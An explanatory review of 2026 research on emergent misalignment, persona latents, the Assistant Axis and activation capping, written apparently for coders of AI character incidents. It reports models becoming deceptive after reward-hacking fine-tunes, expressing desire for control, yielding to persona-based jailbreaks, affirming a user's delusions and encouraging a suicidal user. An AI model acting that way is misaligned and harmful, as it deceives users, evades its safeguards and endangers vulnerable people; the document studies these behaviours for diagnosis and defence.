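Something similar happened with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by cheating. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on the tests used to check the code. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, but latent #10 was more active in it than in a model trained on honest answers. Other tests showed the model had become more deceptive. For instance, it more often gave confident answers to questions it could answer only with tools it didn't have. Yet adding latent #10 to the original GPT-4o did not increase that kind of deception.

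An early warning like this is useful to a developer, who can investigate before anyone is harmed. An incident coder should be more careful with it, because a chatbot could have a raised reading for months without causing an incident, then be involved in one for some other reason.

Misaligned models are also easy to repair, so the evidence may not last. Training on insecure code made a GPT-4o model misaligned, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code returned it almost exactly to normal. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned, though latent #10 did not fall all the way back to its original level. If a developer repaired a chatbot soon after an incident, an investigator would need a saved copy of the faulty version to get a reliable reading.

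The misaligned models misbehaved in different ways, which is a bigger problem for a coding category. Wang and colleagues profiled each model's misbehaviour on a wider set of prompts. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Obvious errors in the training data led to absurd answers and recommendations of illegal acts more often than subtle errors did. Steering with single latents also gave distinct profiles. Latent #10 increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while latent #31 could increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any one latent.

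Entering "toxic persona" for all of these models would hide differences that the same SAE can partly detect. The sarcasm latents #31 and #55 tended to be active in models trained on obvious errors, while a latent for understatement tended to be active in models trained on subtle errors. A list of the most active latents would therefore be more informative than a single label, although the researchers caution that they have only a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour.

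A coder can't determine the cause of an incident by asking the chatbot to describe itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully reported that they were misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of them had taken on one consistent evil character.

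### Four open models and a million web documents

OpenAI's results concerned its own models. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues reported a similar search in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject alone would cancel out. The same kind of control would help an investigator determine whether a particular update had harmed a chatbot.

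Vetter and colleagues picked 126 of the latents that had changed most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested a role in misalignment, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Steering with 25 of these made a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest was a Gemma 3 latent that is active when users try to switch the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. The strongest latent in Qwen made only 16% of answers misaligned. Random latents almost never had such an effect in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, but the researchers give no figures for random latents in Gemma 3.

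As in OpenAI's work, the latents that had increased most were not reliably the ones that steered best. Some latents could also cause misalignment but not remove it. The strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair misaligned models across all three fields. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a latent works best when the latent represents the way the model went wrong. If so, an investigator could subtract several latents from a faulty chatbot, one at a time, and the one whose subtraction restored good behaviour would be the best candidate for the mechanism.

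They then looked for text that might have given rise to these latents, using a million documents from an open collection of web text because the developers' training data is not public. The latents were most active on descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and control, and mocking opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after a language model had tidied them up and arranged them as answers to questions. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, fine-tuning on those made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random documents. So finding many stories about villains in a chatbot's training data would give a coder only weak evidence about why the chatbot had behaved like a villain.

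### Whether the character was there before

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. It proposes that post-training selects and refines the Assistant from among the characters a model has already learned, and that any later training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. An answer with a hidden security hole is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic person than from a competent and ethical one. Malicious people do other harmful things as well, so training on such answers changes the model's answers on every subject.

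Bayes' rule shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a good one to write insecure code unasked. One example raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of 34%, and a second raises them to 2,500 to 99, or 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the odds would hardly change. This accounts for Betley's result with the security course and for inoculation prompting, in which developers prevent emergent misalignment by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts.

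Marks and colleagues see the toxic persona latent as support for their account, because it is also active on quotations in pre-training text. They add that latents left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those that form later. Researchers might therefore find familiar characters partly because their tools are best at finding them. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account covers.

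*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested whether the relevant structure exists before a model becomes misaligned. Nadaf had an unaltered Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The differences from four unrelated fields largely shared a small set of directions, called a subspace.

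Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise made 27.7% of answers misaligned. The figure fell to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned without any training. This is strong evidence for a cause inside the model, because Nadaf had fixed the subspace before creating any misaligned model with it. But the study covers only one model, and removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether this removed something specific to misalignment or the model's capacity to represent any bad character.

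The timing of the removal also made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared. This complicates testing a causal claim about a persona vector by replaying an incident with the direction removed. Most of the bad behaviour could remain in the replay even if the direction had been essential when the behaviour first developed.

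*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a difficulty for the persona selection model. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the adviser began to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned model did the same in 16% of ordinary chats where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Yet the stories were about humans, so they contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

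In another experiment, the helpful characters in the stories started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the dismissive characters started talking about crows. The fine-tuned assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit much more often. Initial training is unlikely to have supplied a character who brings up bees when told not to do something, so selection from an existing cast doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result. *Story Imprinting* proposes that the model matches patterns between its internal states. If its state in a chat is similar enough to its state at the corresponding point in the stories, it produces the behaviour that followed in the stories.

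### Explanations that don't need an evil character

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this persona-model collapse and think it can happen alongside a shift towards a darker character. They had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent.

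Much of that inconsistency comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The consistency score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code, but it also fell by an average of 60% after training on secure code. The evidence from inside the models is even weaker. Costa and Vicente examined activations only in Qwen3-235B. At its final layer, the activations for different characters varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the model trained on secure code was only about half a percentage point.

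In their most telling comparison, the misaligned models answered the moral questionnaire as themselves, and most gave high ratings to every moral value, including care and fairness. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when they played toxic characters. If training had simply selected a toxic character, the two sets of answers should have been similar. On their view, latent #10 might be a sign that the model no longer represents the assistant distinctly, which would make "toxic persona" a misleading name.

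In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue, without appealing to personas, that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from that average to each of 822 test prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell with distance and 0 that the two were unrelated. They found no such pattern when they used a prompt to make a model play an evil character.

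That contrast fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with an evil character, because such a character should be evil on every subject. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. When the researchers took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

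The correlation is less decisive than it first appears. The average uses the layer that worked best in each case, though Li and colleagues found the pattern in many other layers. For the advice datasets, the prompts nearest the training data also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended prompts leave more room for a harmful answer. More fundamentally, distance predicts where a model will misbehave but doesn't explain why training it on bad car maintenance advice should lead it to suggest bank robbery.

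### What would tell the explanations apart

Nadaf describes one more explanation without a persona, which treats the breadth of the effect as a by-product. Training adjusts whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to control unrelated behaviour. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What training changes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | Which character the assistant is | Misbehaviour fits a recognisable character, and an innocent reason for the bad examples prevents it |
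| Persona-model collapse | How well the model keeps characters apart | All characters become cruder and less consistent |
| Matching of internal states | What the model does in a particular state | Even arbitrary habits appear wherever a chat resembles the training text |
| Similarity to training data | Answers to prompts near the data | Misbehaviour fades with distance and depends on format |
| By-product of training | Directions that unrelated behaviours share | Spreading the same amount of bad data over more fields does not strengthen the effect |

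Nadaf tried the test in the last row. Training on bad data from four fields together made misaligned answers more likely than combining four separately trained models, even when the total amount of data was the same. This favours an explanation based on character. But the result reversed on a measure that also included well-behaved answers, and graded answers did not reliably confirm the original result.

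Costa and Vicente propose separating selection from collapse by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers to the character questionnaire. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed intact, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

Researchers could test whether persona selection or similarity to the training data better explains a model's behaviour by measuring latent #10 on prompts at different distances from that data. A change of character should raise the latent even on distant prompts, whereas a purely local effect should fade with distance. Wang and colleagues found that their latents distinguished misaligned models better on prompts chosen to bring out misbehaviour than on unrelated everyday prompts. This is only weak evidence of fading, because they did not sort the prompts by distance.

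Until somebody runs these tests, a coder would do better to record "toxic persona latent raised after fine-tuning" than "model adopted a malicious persona". A raised latent is a measurement consistent with all of the explanations, but saying that the model adopted a persona assumes that persona selection is correct.

### Which incidents the finding could apply to

The best incidents to test for this feature are those in which a developer trains a model further and its behaviour then worsens on subjects the training did not cover. An investigator could run the same prompts through the old and new versions and look for a rise in latent #10, or in its counterpart if the model is not GPT-4o. The investigator could then subtract that latent from the new version to test whether it contributes to the bad behaviour.

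An incident does not belong in this group just because a chatbot with bad training data made a harmful remark. Luda, the Korean chatbot that made bigoted remarks, had inappropriate content in its training data and may have reproduced it. Emergent misalignment would be a better explanation if training on one kind of bad content had led to a very different kind of misbehaviour.

The comparison can't explain why an unchanged model behaves strangely in an odd conversation, because there is no difference between versions to measure. Microsoft attributed Bing Chat's behaviour to long sessions and its users' tone, and if that was right, there was no faulty update to find. An investigator could still measure latent #10 at each turn of such a conversation, but a high reading wouldn't show that training had damaged the model, because a user can raise the latent's activation in an ordinary GPT-4o just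 by asking for an unscrupulous character.

Some incidents could involve both a change in training and an unusual conversation. The model in *Story Imprinting* gave harmful advice only after an insult, so a transcript might resemble one from Bing Chat, where a helpful assistant turns against a rude user. Comparing the model with its earlier version on polite test prompts could easily miss the change. It would be better to compare them on the same rude conversations. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 0.3% of these conversations before fine-tuning and 16% afterwards, so the insult triggered a behaviour that fine-tuning had made much more likely.

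## The Assistant Axis: what it shows about character changes within a conversation

Many character incidents involve a chatbot that starts a conversation normally and ends it strangely, with no update to the model in between. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure such changes. The axis is a direction that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant character. A falling reading means the model is moving away from the assistant character, whatever it is turning into. The measurement should therefore be useful to a coder who doesn't know in advance whether to look for hostility, mysticism or grandiosity.

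### How Lu and colleagues built the axis

The researchers tested three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, from editors and jesters to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work, because a tactful character and a bitter one would answer it differently. The models also answered the questions as themselves.

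Models don't always take on a role completely. A model asked to be a lawyer may offer legal advice while still describing itself as an AI. The researchers therefore used a judge model to sort the answers by how fully the model played the role, and they kept full and partial performances separate. For each set with at least ten answers, they averaged the activations at a middle layer. They call each average a role vector, and obtained 377 to 463 per model.

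The Assistant Axis used principal component analysis to find how the characters differed. This method finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. The first component had practical roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end, and characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant's distance from the practical end was within 3% of the full range of roles. On the other leading components, it was somewhere in the middle. So the largest difference among hundreds of characters was roughly how much each one resembled the assistant.

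Roles fell in a similar order along the first component in every model, with a correlation above 0.92 between each pair of models. That is encouraging for a coding category, given how much two models differed on traits such as "evil" and "impolite" in the audit of 53 traits. Because the similarity is only in the order of the roles, each model would still need its own threshold. Later components were much less similar across models. The third had a correlation of 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's was nearly unrelated to either.

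Lu and colleagues also found that the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 assistant replies from a collection of chats. The rest probably reflects things like subject matter and sentence structure. A reading on the Assistant Axis therefore summarises only part of a fairly small share of the model's activity.

The axis itself comes from a subtraction. Lu and colleagues took the average activations of the default assistant and subtracted the average of all the fully played roles:

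axis = average(default assistant) − average(role vectors)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the role vectors for a lawyer, a pirate and a ghost were (5, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 3). If the default assistant's average is (6, 6), the axis is the difference, (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) after dividing by its length. The projections onto the axis are 8.4 for the assistant, 5.8 for the lawyer, 2.4 for the ghost and 2.0 for the pirate.

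At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of their models, that component did not clearly separate the assistant from other characters.

### Steering towards and away from the assistant

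Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on other identities. The researchers assigned roles such as economist or debugger and asked questions like "Where did you come from?" Qwen answered that it was a language model when it wasn't steered, but claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo when steered away from the assistant. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama's were about evenly split.

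Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. Gemma, playing a judge, described itself as having been "forged in the fires of the Legal Forge". Steering along a single direction can therefore produce this style even when the user has asked an ordinary question. A similar shift might explain some incidents in which a chatbot starts hinting at cosmic secrets, but the steering result doesn't show that it caused any particular one.

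Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks that tell the model to play somebody likely to comply with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 of these jailbreaks, which succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time without steering. The same kinds of request succeeded between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time without the character. When steering prevented a jailbreak from succeeding, the model usually redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing outright.

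The axis also partly predates post-training. When the researchers applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained, steering towards the assistant end produced more text in the voice of therapists and consultants and less about religious purposes.

### Four kinds of conversation

To study changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three different language models play the user. They set up four kinds of conversation: help with coding, help with writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each pairing of a chatbot with a simulated user, they ran 100 conversations of each kind, lasting up to 15 turns. They gave the chatbot no system prompt.

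On average, the chatbots stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, every chatbot moved much further from it, with every simulated user. Llama moved furthest in philosophical discussions, and Gemma also moved somewhat during writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular literary voices.

The researchers then grouped the user messages that came just before the highest and lowest readings. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Low readings followed messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for writing in a specific voice, or pressed the model to describe its inner experience (one user complained that it was "still hedging"). None of these is an attack on the model, so a coder who searched a transcript only for jailbreaks would miss the likely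 trigger.

A low reading can also be harmless. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the assistant with sparse autoencoders, finds that latents separating assistant replies from ordinary storytelling also move the model along a direction built in the same way as the Assistant Axis. The paper uses that direction only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant. If part of the axis separates assistants from storytellers, a user who asks for a ghost story will lower the reading even though the model is doing what the user asked.

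### Whether "drift" is the right word

Lu and colleagues call movement away from the assistant "persona drift". Their next analysis suggests something other than the slow buildup over a conversation that "drift" implies and that Microsoft described when it said long sessions confused Bing Chat.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used a regression to predict the reading of the reply that followed. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in that reading, but only 10% of the variance in how much the reading had changed since the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message rather than on where the model was before.

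These two figures can't establish that on their own. Suppose every coding conversation stays near 8 on the axis and every therapy-like conversation stays near 4, with small random changes between turns. Almost any message would be enough to identify the kind of conversation, so it would predict the model's position well but changes in position poorly. This would be true even if the whole conversation, rather than the latest message, had put the model at 4. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on what came before it. A cleaner test would be to send the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

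One of the paper's case studies gives more direct evidence. A user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and the reading dropped as Qwen complied. It fell further when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations about investing. After enough of these, the reading returned to the assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. The reading changed in response to individual messages, which fits the regression, but it took several turns to recover fully, so the earlier conversation probably mattered too.

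For a coding category, "departure from the default assistant" would be a safer name than "drift" because it doesn't imply a speed. The entry could then describe the path as a sudden drop after one message, a gradual decline, or a drop followed by recovery. A coder should reserve "drift" for a decline that continues while the user's messages stay much the same. If the user's messages become steadily more intense, the model may be responding to each one as it would have at the start of the conversation.

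### Distance from the assistant is not harm

A model can leave its assistant character without doing anything wrong. To measure how leaving the character relates to complying with harmful requests, Lu and colleagues combined each of the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model complied. They then compared that rate with the Assistant Axis reading from the opening exchange.

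The correlation between distance along the axis and harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52, and models near the assistant end very rarely complied. A straight-line relationship with distance therefore explains 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful responses (the square of the correlation), leaving 73% to 85% unexplained. A single reply would be even harder to predict, because the researchers averaged over 440 requests for each opening, which removes much of the randomness.

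The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. The two roles differ in a direction that the axis doesn't measure. In the two-number example, an angel at (0, 5) and a demon at (3, 1) would both have a projection of 3.0 on the axis, well below the assistant's 8.4.

The evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out a mechanism than for confirming one. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice while its reading on the Assistant Axis stayed in the assistant's normal range, a coder would have good reason to look for another explanation, such as a factual error or a gap in safety training. A low reading would show that the model had left its usual character, but the coder would need other measurements, perhaps persona vectors, to find out which character it had adopted.

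### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also devised a way to keep a model near its assistant character, called activation capping. Ordinary steering pushes on every reply, whereas capping intervenes only when the reading falls below a chosen minimum, τ. At each capped layer, it replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

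With the axis from the earlier example, (0.8, 0.6), and τ set to 8, a reply at (6, 6) has a projection of 8.4, so capping does not change it. The demon at (3, 1) has a projection of 3.0, which is 5 below τ, so capping adds 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3) and moves it to (7, 4). The angel at (0, 5) also has a projection of 3.0, so the same shift moves it to (4, 8). Both now have a projection of 8.0, but they are as far apart as before, because capping changes only the part of the activations that lies along the axis.

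Capping a single layer wasn't enough. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On the 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, these settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose these settings from many candidates by comparing results on the same kinds of test, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts.

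Lu and colleagues set the capping threshold at about the default assistant's average reading. This is higher than Anthropic suggests when it describes capping as a light touch that intervenes only when activations leave the normal range. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below the threshold. Capping did no visible damage on the tests, but an investigator who replays an incident with it would be comparing the chatbot with a version held to an unusually assistant-like standard, not simply with the chatbot as it was before it changed.

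### Two harmful conversations

The researchers replayed several conversations this way. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and that the two of them were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen's early replies were cautious. As the user pushed back, the reading fell and Qwen began to affirm the user's beliefs, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen hedged about its own consciousness and did not encourage the delusion.

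In another conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama. Llama's replies moved from caution to claims of a special bond as its Assistant Axis reading slowly declined. When the user alluded to suicide, Llama didn't treat it as an emergency and replied with encouragement. With capping, its replies acknowledged serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible response to somebody at risk.

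These conversations resemble the messages about ChatGPT that reached OpenAI's leaders in the spring of 2025, and they make it plausible that something similar happened inside that model. But they are illustrations, and the researchers also used them to confirm their choice of capping settings. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, although a real user might have responded differently to more careful replies.

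### Beyond three models and simulated users

Lu and colleagues caution that their simulated users may not behave like real people. Their three models were not among the most capable available, and none used written reasoning before answering (Qwen can do this, but they switched it off). They also think a straight line is probably too simple to represent the whole assistant character. Some of that character may be in the model's weights without appearing in its activations.

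The axis also varies with the language used to build it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares axes built in 31 languages. The Chinese axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.62 with the English one and averaged 0.51 with the axes for the other 29 languages. Those 29 averaged 0.79 with one another. A low reading from a Chinese conversation on the English axis could therefore mean that the chatbot had changed character or that the investigator had used the wrong axis.

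The most extensive test on newer models measures behaviour instead of activations. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly on software, in which people worked with AI coding tools. They copied one long session at 12 points, gave each copy to 23 models, and asked questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored each answer from 0 (fully personal) to 3 (fully assistant-like). They compared each model's scores with its scores after meaningless filler text of the same length.

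Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models that Lu and colleagues studied, had a gap of about zero. In a later run on models from 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6, so results from one model don't carry over to another, even within one company.

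Ding and colleagues contrast their results with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models near the assistant end of the axis. The conflict is sharpest for Qwen 3 32B, which both teams studied, because its answers became more personal after all 57 sessions. But Lu and colleagues measured the model while it was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues set the code aside and asked a personal question. Both results could be right if the model's character depends mostly on the latest message.

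The timing is also evidence against a slow build-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step of the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Neither gap then rose steadily over the next 1,500 steps. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history. The models seem to have picked up a manner of speaking from the kind of text in their context.

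An incident coder should be careful with these scores for two reasons. First, they can reflect behaviour that isn't an incident, such as a chatbot naming Python as its favourite language. Second, the size of the effect depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed better about which models changed more than others.

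Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis controls the behaviour they measured. When they steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant after a coding session, its reading on the axis recovered as expected, but its answers did not become more assistant-like and the judge's score fell by 0.24. This is weak evidence against the axis controlling the behaviour, because the test used one layer and only three steering strengths besides zero, and capping had needed several layers to work. The result still suggests that a normal reading doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

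### Where long conversations end up

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, suggest another way to think about a chatbot that ends up behaving strangely. An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. They had pairs of models, either two copies of the same model or two different models, debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They tracked the replies using text embeddings and did not examine activations.

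Copies of the same model tended to finish in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the instructions to argue for or against, and when they repeated some of the debates. The repeated debates are better evidence that the regions are distinct than the researchers' main score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread within one model's replies. They treat any value above 1 as separation, but two models with identical distributions of replies would score 2, because the distance includes the spread of both. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

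When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku changed little, and its partners shifted towards its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's report that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages in more than 90% of conversations. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

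If a chatbot reaches the same mystical ending from many different openings, the ending is one of its usual behaviors, and the user did little more than keep the conversation going. A coder might otherwise assume that the user pulled the chatbot out of character. An investigator could check whether the ending recurs by running the model from a range of harmless openings. The evidence so far comes from models talking to models, and a human user would probably interrupt the pattern more often.

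### Two meanings of "persona drift"

Many researchers use "persona drift" to mean departure from a character that a developer has set in the prompt, rather than from the default assistant. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating conversations between simulated people, checks for this by repeating fixed questions, such as how the character copes with stress. One sign of drift is that the answers become generic.

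These two kinds of drift can go in opposite directions. If a developer tells a companion chatbot to be a sarcastic pirate and after an hour it starts writing like a polite assistant, it has drifted away from its prompted character but towards the assistant end of the axis. A database that used the same label for this event and for Qwen's encouragement of a delusion would group opposite changes together.

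*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines a version of this failure in which an AI agent loses the system-level instructions that assign its persona, although the conversation still contains plenty of information about that persona. An investigator might be able to identify that upstream cause from the system's logs, without access to activations.

A chatbot can stray from a prompted role more as a conversation goes on, even if its drift from the default assistant often doesn't increase. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports on 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults, in which 455 of 4,338 assistant turns strayed from the assigned role. In sessions on physical wellness, the share rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth of the session to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Many of these turns showed lapses in function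 or boundaries rather than a new identity.

Some researchers also use "persona drift" for behaviour that nobody has measured inside a model. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests chatbots by having another model play a user who tries to form a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot over up to 12 turns. Based on the Assistant Axis results, it treats the chatbot's acceptance of the bond as a type of persona drift, but it scores only the transcript.

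| Source | Expected character | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Default assistant | Activations during replies |
| Ding and colleagues | The model's manner after filler text | A judge's scores for replies |
| *CoMPASS* | Assistant that resists a one-sided bond | Scores for each turn |
| *SPASM* | Character set in the prompt | Answers to repeated questions |
| *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* | Assigned role as a care assistant | Labels on each turn |

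Only the work in the first row provides evidence from inside the model. The other measurements describe the model's output, and a coder who uses them should record them as output descriptions.

The expected character also determines what counts as a normal reading. For Bing Chat, an investigator would naturally compare readings with those of the default assistant. Luda had the character of a 20-year-old student, and a chatbot like that might be far from the assistant end of the axis even when it works as its developer intended. To show that it had changed during an incident, the investigator would need readings from its ordinary conversations.

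## Telling an internal state from the cause of the incident

In a character incident, an upstream cause, such as a new reward signal, puts the model into an internal state, which leads to an output that may harm somebody. A persona label such as "toxic persona latent raised" describes only the internal state. Two incidents can share that state but need different fixes if one began with a careless system prompt and the other with bad training data.

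Developers have published explanations for three well-known changes in a chatbot's manner. OpenAI explained why its models kept mentioning goblins and why an update to GPT-4o flattered its users, and xAI explained a day of antisemitic posts by Grok.

### The goblin metaphors

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models often put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. This was mostly harmless, so it barely counts as a character incident, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its source in unusual detail.

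Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch. OpenAI found the first clue to the cause with GPT-5.4, when it noticed that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions per response were about 78 times as common with the setting as without it.

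The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which could explain some of this. It could not easily explain why the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI looked at training. It compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

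OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if they tripled from 3% to 9% of responses with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% of responses without it. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which the model learns to mention creatures more often and some of its outputs are then used in later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

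OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction affects the output without removing the trained habit.

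All of OpenAI's evidence came from counting words and comparing reward scores. OpenAI reported no persona measurement, and one probably wouldn't have helped it identify the reward as the cause. A high "playful" reading in Nerdy responses would have been unsurprising, because the prompt asked for playfulness.

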